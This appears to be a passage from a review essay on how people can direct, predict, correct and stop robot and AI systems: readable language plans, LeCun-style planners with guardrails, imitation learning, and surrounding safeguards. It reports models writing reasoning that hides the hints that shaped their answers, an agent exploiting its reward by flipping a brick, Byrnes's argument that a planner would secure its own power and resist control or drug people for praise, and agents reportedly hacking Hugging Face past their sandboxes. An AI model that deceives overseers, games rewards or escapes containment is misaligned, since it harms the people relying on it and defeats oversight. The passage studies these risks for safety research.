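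Recorded actions don't have such strong connections. In Minecraft, a player who walks across a field may be about to chop down a tree or hunt a cow, and the key presses so far may be identical. The player's next action depends on an intention that the recording doesn't include. To make a model of raw actions hunt, a user would need to supply a beginning that leads to hunting, and such a beginning may not exist.

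Cai and colleagues represent this intention with a latent variable, z, which is a list of numbers that the model has to work out for itself. During training, an encoder receives the whole video of a demonstration and produces z. The policy receives z along with the images up to the present moment, and learns to predict the next action. For demonstrations without labels, the loss is

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, z) + β D

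where D measures how much the estimate of z from the whole video differs from an estimate based on the first frame alone. The first term rewards a z that helps to predict the actions. The second limits how much information z can carry, and β sets the balance between them.

The balance is hard to get right. If z carries too much information, it can store the movements themselves, which Cai and colleagues call mechanical imitation. Suppose a video shows a player walking forward and mining a diamond. In a different cave, a policy that copies the player's steps may walk into lava, while one that has learned the aim will go round it. If z carries too little information, the policy learns to act without it, and the user can no longer control the policy. This failure, called posterior collapse, resembles that of a robot policy that ignores its instructions.

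Many versions of z between these extremes predict the recorded actions about equally well, so the recordings alone can't determine which one matches what people mean. *GROOT-2* therefore adds some demonstrations with written labels. A second encoder turns each label into a z, and training brings that z close to the one from the matching video. A user can then direct the policy with a sentence or an example video.

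The labels made a large difference on Language Table, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm pushes coloured blocks. An earlier version of the model that learned without labels succeeded in 8% of attempts to follow a video. It copied the arm's path but ignored the blocks' colours and shapes. With labels on half of the demonstrations, *GROOT-2* succeeded in 76% of attempts with videos and 82% with sentences. Labelling more of the data did little to improve how well it followed sentences.

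About 35% of the Minecraft recordings used to train *GROOT-2* had labels. The policy succeeded in 43% of hunting tasks when given a sentence and 48% when given a video. OpenAI's Minecraft policy, which takes no instructions, succeeded in 20%. The earlier model, trained without labels, succeeded in 28% and tended to repeat the attack action, whereas *GROOT-2* followed the animals.

The labels don't have to cover every task. The Minecraft data had no written instructions for climbing a mountain, but adding all the unlabelled recordings made the policy about five times as good at following videos of it. A person can ask the robot for such a task by showing it an example, even if nobody has described the task to it in words.

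## What each position implies for control of the resulting systems

A controllable robot follows instructions, but people may also need to predict what it will do, correct it when it goes wrong and stop it. Researchers have suggested four ways to get this control: have the system plan in language, give it explicit objectives, train it to copy people, or rely on the equipment and oversight around it. These approaches partly conflict, because some ways of making a system more capable remove a safeguard that another approach depends on.

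### Plans that people can read

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that people can direct and inspect an AI system more easily when it plans in ordinary language. Their "language agents" are programs that keep goals, observations and plans in text files. The program repeatedly gives a language model the relevant sentences, prompts it for a plan and acts on the output. In Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, one agent had the goal of running in a local election. It spent the day asking the other residents for votes, which anyone who had read its file could have predicted.

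Directing a system through rewards is harder than directing it through language. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over instead. The user of a language agent can write that the red brick should go on the blue one, and the language model already has enough common sense to rule out flipping. The user can correct the agent by editing the goal or adding a constraint such as "Do not harm humans". A second language model could grade each plan for danger and block the dangerous ones before the agent acts.

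Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the future would be much less safe if systems handled physical objects without writing down their plans. They give the example of successors to Gato, a 2022 network that learned to act in many settings without stating reasons. Most VLAs work this way, since they output only movements.

To illustrate how much language agents might help, they start from an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith. It implies a chance of about 10% that advanced AI, once people have built it, causes a catastrophe by escaping human control. The estimate multiplies four probabilities. If language agents cut two of these to a tenth and halve another, the result is

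0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005

or 0.05%. Smaller cuts give 1.9%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose the cuts for illustration, and even the smaller ones are plausible only if the written plan largely determines what the system does.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what influenced its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions that hinted at an answer, for example by mentioning what the user thought. The models sometimes wrote reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody would give an agent biased prompts, and that GPT-4 didn't make these errors when they tried similar prompts. The first reply is doubtful for a household robot, because its input includes whatever people near it say. Later models also had the problem. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested Claude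 3.7 Sonnet with several kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that it would be very hard for the language model inside an agent to secretly promote its own goals, partly because nobody tells it that its outputs drive an agent. This was more plausible in 2023 than it is now, because developers have since trained models specifically to operate computers and act as agents.

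A written plan can also be mistaken even when it appears sincere. In the office trials by Berman and colleagues, some older models walked the robot away from its target table while writing that it was getting nearer. The text may well have shown why the robot kept walking, but it was wrong about the robot's position. A second language model that read only the text would have approved the plan.

Robot policies that write their reasoning before they move allow a more direct test. In 2024, Michał Zawalski and colleagues trained a VLA to output a command only after writing out a list of steps, the current step, the direction the hand should move and the positions of objects in the picture. Its success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose by 28 percentage points. People could also correct the robot by changing the written reasoning, so the text did affect the movement.

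However, other AI models had written the reasoning in the training data to fit movements that demonstrators had already made. The policy learned to write a plausible explanation and to copy a movement, but the loss did not require the explanation to be the reason for the movement. In 2025, William Chen and colleagues trained policies to write reasoning and then let them act without it. These policies still did clearly better than policies that had never learned to write it. Learning to explain movements had evidently improved the network's internal states, which the robot could use whether or not it wrote anything. So the plan is evidence of what such a robot will do, but the robot may also rely on information that the plan leaves out.

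Even when the robot follows a plan exactly, the plan leaves out most of the movement, including details that matter a great deal to someone standing beside the robot.

Being easy to direct also makes a system more useful to people with bad intentions. The critic Yum argues that, for this reason, making AI systems easier to align is likely to reduce safety overall. Kirk-Giannini shares some of this concern but replies that the original argument was about catastrophes in which people lose control of a system, not ones they cause on purpose.

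### Explicit objectives and a world model

Yann LeCun doubts that any amount of readable reasoning would make a text predictor reliable. In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, called language models "not controllable" and gave a short argument. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

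P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

As with a cloned robot policy, even a small chance of error at each step makes a long run without one unlikely.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from one. Current models often correct their own mistakes or run a program to check their work. Claude Fable 5.2 could hardly have finished any of the long jobs in Robots' Last Exam if every small error had made the job fail.

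LeCun has a better argument about training. Developers improve a language model's behaviour partly by showing it good answers. *Learning Abstractions*, an interview (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), discusses the problem that people can always ask something the examples don't cover, and the model may then fail at something very basic. The robot policies that followed familiar instructions but not new combinations of the same words fit this description.

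LeCun's alternative is a planner with a world model. Like V-JEPA 2, it searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost, which is

C(s_H) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_H)

where s₁ to s_H are the states that the world model predicts, C measures how far the last of them is from the goal, and G is a guardrail cost that is high for dangerous states. V-JEPA 2 uses only the first term. People would direct such a system by setting C, and they could predict its behaviour by examining the states it forecasts. If a forecast turned out to be wrong, they would train the world model on what actually happened. The guardrail would rule out a dangerous plan before the robot moved at all. LeCun describes such a system as safe "By design, not by fine-tuning".

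For longer tasks, LeCun proposes several levels of planning, each with its own guardrails. For a trip from New York to Paris, the top level plans to go to the airport, a lower level plans to take a taxi, and the lowest plans how to reach the street.

The guardrails are penalties added to the task penalty, so the planner can accept a guardrail penalty to avoid a larger task penalty. If a child's fingers are on the edge of an open drawer, leaving it open might have a task penalty of 10, while shutting it has no task penalty but a guardrail penalty of 8 for hurting the child. The planner shuts the drawer because 8 is less than 10. A guardrail penalty of 100 would prevent this, but someone has to choose a suitable number for every kind of harm. Engineers could instead forbid dangerous states, but if they forbid every state with any risk, the planner may find no permitted way to shut a drawer.

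The guardrail also applies only to the states that the world model predicts. If the model fails to predict that the child will reach into the drawer, G is zero and the plan counts as safe. LeCun points out that living things are much harder to predict than objects that obey simple physical laws. His world models leave out unpredictable details, and the higher levels leave out more. This makes prediction easier, but the missing details could include a small movement of a child's hand.

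Searching over more plans makes the world model's errors matter more. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that would each cost 10, and the model's cost estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be about 6.8 on average, although that plan would still cost 10. If the planner compared only ten plans, the lowest estimate would average about 8.5. A more thorough search therefore tends to pick a plan whose cost the model underestimates by more, unless the model also improves.

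LeCun has partial answers to this. The planner can prepare for the worst case among several predictions, and a world model could estimate how reliable its own predictions are. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun says that a system unsure what an action will do should try it and correct the model, as babies do when they drop toys from a high chair to see whether they fall. This is safe with toys, but a robot shouldn't learn by experiment what happens when a heavy cabinet tips over near a child.

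Worden (2026) argues that large neural networks are inherently unreliable, because nobody can produce a workable theory of how one functions or extrapolate from a limited number of tests to every possible use. He concludes that a network needs a provably safe guardrail, and other researchers have proposed world models for this purpose. This supports LeCun's approach, but LeCun's world models are neural networks too. If Worden is right about networks in general, a learned world model can't provide the required proof of safety.

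The objective may also be wrong even if the predictions are right. LeCun's design, set out in the 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, gives the system a permanent "intrinsic cost". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* says this cost covers such things as damage to the robot and violations of built-in rules. A second part, the critic, learns to predict this cost in future situations. The 2022 paper also suggests costs that resemble hunger and pain, and rewards for curiosity, human company and praise.

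In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Byrnes argues that such a system could come to resist control. If a robot is penalized for a low battery and people might not recharge it, a capable planner can reduce the expected penalty by securing its own power supply. Removing that penalty wouldn't solve the problem, because a system that stays switched on and has more resources can achieve many useful goals more easily.

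The rewards for kindness are also difficult to write. LeCun's paper doesn't explain how to do it, so Byrnes imagines a likely method. People score video frames for whether someone nearby is happy or praising the robot, and a network learns to predict the scores. A planner could then get high scores by giving people drugs that make them euphoric and grateful, or by making videos that fool the network. Both this network and the critic have to score situations far from their training data, while the planner searches for the ones they score too highly.

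Byrnes describes a system far more capable than any current robot, and a robot arm that opens drawers has no means of drugging someone. But the agent that flipped the Lego brick already exploited, on a small scale, a loophole in its reward, and a planner that searches better can find more of them.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be permanent so that the system can't drift towards bad behaviour. His paper rules out changes from outside as well as through learning, so people couldn't correct the objective if it turned out to be bad. According to The Decoder, LeCun considers doomsday scenarios exaggerated but accepts that the morality of future machines will depend on how people define their goals and guardrails. Byrnes objects that nobody yet knows how to define them well enough.

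### Copying people

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) worries less about AI systems that imitate people than about those that search for actions that bring about some outcome. Random actions would never achieve something as difficult as building up a company, so he thinks a system that did this would, in practice, have to be either searching or doing what a skilled person would do. In his view, a system that searches will use any method that works, so a penalty for lying teaches it to avoid getting caught, while imitation passes on people's restraint along with their skills.

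Byrnes believes that language models get almost all their abilities from predicting human writing, and that this is why they aren't ruthless by default. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he calls imitation "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior", because a prediction of what a person would write becomes the model's own output.

Behavioural cloning does the same with movements. A robot that has cloned people opening drawers copies their movements rather than searching for ways to get a drawer open, so it has no reason to tear the front off a drawer that sticks. If this position is right, people can predict the robot roughly as they would predict the demonstrators, and correct it with more demonstrations. It should also be easier to stop than a planner, because it has no objective that stopping would frustrate. It is harder to direct, because cloned policies often ignore the words of an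 instruction and a recording reveals little about a person's goal.

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda gave the idea a mathematical form. Their imitator starts with many hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses actions, and it updates the probability of each as it observes more. It then gives every action the lowest probability that any of the still plausible hypotheses gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do. For a robot in front of a drawer, the calculation might look like this:

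| | Pull | Wait | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Hypothesis B | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If either hypothesis is true, the imitator never chooses an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. The more the hypotheses disagree, the more often the imitator asks. If A predicted with certainty that the demonstrator would pull and B predicted with certainty that they would wait, the imitator would always ask.

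Cohen and colleagues proved that requests to the demonstrator become rare as the imitator learns. They also proved an upper limit on the probability that the imitator causes an event the demonstrator would have been very unlikely to cause, although this limit is higher than the demonstrator's own probability of causing it. The limit covers dangerous events without anyone having to define them in advance, as long as the demonstrator avoids them.

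The proof requires that the imitator's initial hypotheses include the correct one and that a demonstrator is always available to answer queries. An ordinary cloned policy lacks this protection because it outputs a command in every situation, however strange, and never queries a demonstrator. A robot that acts thirty times a second can't consult someone about every command, though it could stand still while it waited for an answer.

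Other researchers want to copy more than outward behaviour. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) observe that people explore the world fairly safely, cooperate and understand what others mean. They review several ways to transfer these abilities to AI. In one, which they call an embodied digital twin, a model learns to predict recorded brain activity together with behaviour, then controls a simulated body in a virtual world. Other proposals are to adjust existing AI systems to match brain data, or to infer the rewards that drive the brain's own learning.

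Brain recordings could make a person's goals less ambiguous, since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns what behaviour alone can reveal. Someone who opens a drawer out of habit may show different brain activity from someone who wants what is inside. But researchers would still need assumptions about which activity indicates a desire, and Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that many of the proposals are at a very early stage.

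Mineault and colleagues also acknowledge that people fight wars, favour their own groups and make systematic errors of judgement. A straightforward copy of the human brain would reproduce these faults. Copying one admirable person wouldn't be enough either, because a copy with different experiences might behave differently, just as identical twins can lead very different lives. Mineault and colleagues therefore recommend copying only selected abilities, such as robust perception and cooperation. But choosing those abilities requires a standard of good behaviour that doesn't come from copying.

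Even a careful demonstrator's lapses become more serious when many robots copy them. Suppose a person shuts a drawer on someone's fingers once in every million times they close one. Ten thousand robots that copied this person perfectly, each shutting fifty drawers a day, would together do it about once every two days.

A separate problem is that recordings contain few examples of what to do in unusual situations, such as a fire or a person collapsing, because demonstrators seldom face them. A cloned policy may do something in a fire that no person would do, and it can already drift or respond to the wrong cue under much more ordinary conditions.

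Byrnes doesn't expect the safety of imitation to last, because he thinks people will want AI systems to go far beyond what anyone has done. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position would invent new sciences, as they have since prehistory. The models would have nobody to copy, so they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that only selection by results would work over that long, and that it would gradually dilute whatever the models had learned from people.

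Several readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that reinforcement learning is already a growing part of language models' training, which casts doubt on the claim that nearly all their abilities come from imitation. The reader also noted that people learn from results too, but have social instincts that keep most of them from being ruthless. A system that began by imitating people might keep something similar. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate someone before or after a month of studying mathematics, but cannot imitate the learning itself in a way that would carry over to an entirely new subject.

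Robot developers already face a mild version of this choice. Sutton argues for learning from consequences partly because it makes systems more competent, and π*0.6 did finish more jobs after learning from its own successes and failures. If Byrnes is right, the more a robot is trained this way, the less reason people have to expect human-like restraint from it. The risk is probably small when a robot is rewarded for making espresso and people watch the results. It would be larger for a robot that had to work out its own methods for many different jobs.

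### The equipment and people around the model

A language model's training may be a poor guide to what it can do once engineers connect it to other equipment. Berman and colleagues drew this conclusion from their July trials, in which every model did far better at the arm tasks with MolmoAct than alone. They warn that tests of a model in isolation "will understate what it can do" as part of a robot. Engineers can often add the movement skills a model lacks easily, because pretrained walking policies are widely available for most commercial four-legged robots.

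If control depends on the whole system, people direct a robot partly by choosing its interface. A model that can only call skills with a built-in force limit can't make the robot pull harder than that limit, whatever plan it writes. To predict what the robot will do, engineers have to test the whole system, including aids as simple as a compass or a cursor. If the robot goes wrong, they may be able to replace the controller and keep the model.

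Stopping the robot shouldn't depend on the model. In the office trials, people had to stop the robot before it reached the glass door in one run and while it was dragging the bin in another, because the models hadn't recognised either danger. Cutting the power isn't always safe. A humanoid would fall over, possibly onto someone, so it needs a separate controller that can bring it safely to rest.

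LeCun applies similar reasoning to software agents. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports his view of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun said the agents had done what people asked, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He called such incidents entirely preventable.

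Better sandboxes would help, but an agent may be searching for a way through, and it needs to find only one gap that the designers missed. A household robot can't do its job in a sandbox, because it works in the same room as the people it might hurt.

Engineers can also intervene inside the robot policy, as Bear Häon and colleagues did with two VLAs in 2025. Each layer of these networks adds together many stored lists of numbers, in amounts that depend on the input. The researchers compared these lists with the lists that represent words and found groups related to meanings such as "fast", "slow" and "up". By strengthening one of these groups while the robot was working, they could change the speed or height of its movements, both in simulation and on a real arm, without further training or a change to the instruction.

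This gives an operator another way to correct a robot, but so far mainly for simple qualities of movement. Changing a robot's goal this way seems harder. Li and colleagues had little success doing so by strengthening the effect of a new instruction within π0.5. Internal states can also mislead operators about what a robot will do. For example, the policies that Jiang and colleagues tested internally retained the name of the requested object but reached for a different one. Anyone who gained unauthorised access to a robot's software could also use these internal controls.

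A more basic problem with relying on the whole system is that a capable model can add to it. Berman and colleagues gave models a graphics processor and a simulation, and let them design the rewards, training environment and network for a walking controller. After four hours, GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview consistently produced the best controllers. In the pinball-like game, only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent controller, though it had done relatively poorly when it controlled the flippers in other ways. Withholding a controller therefore limits a model only while it lacks the time and computing power to train its own.
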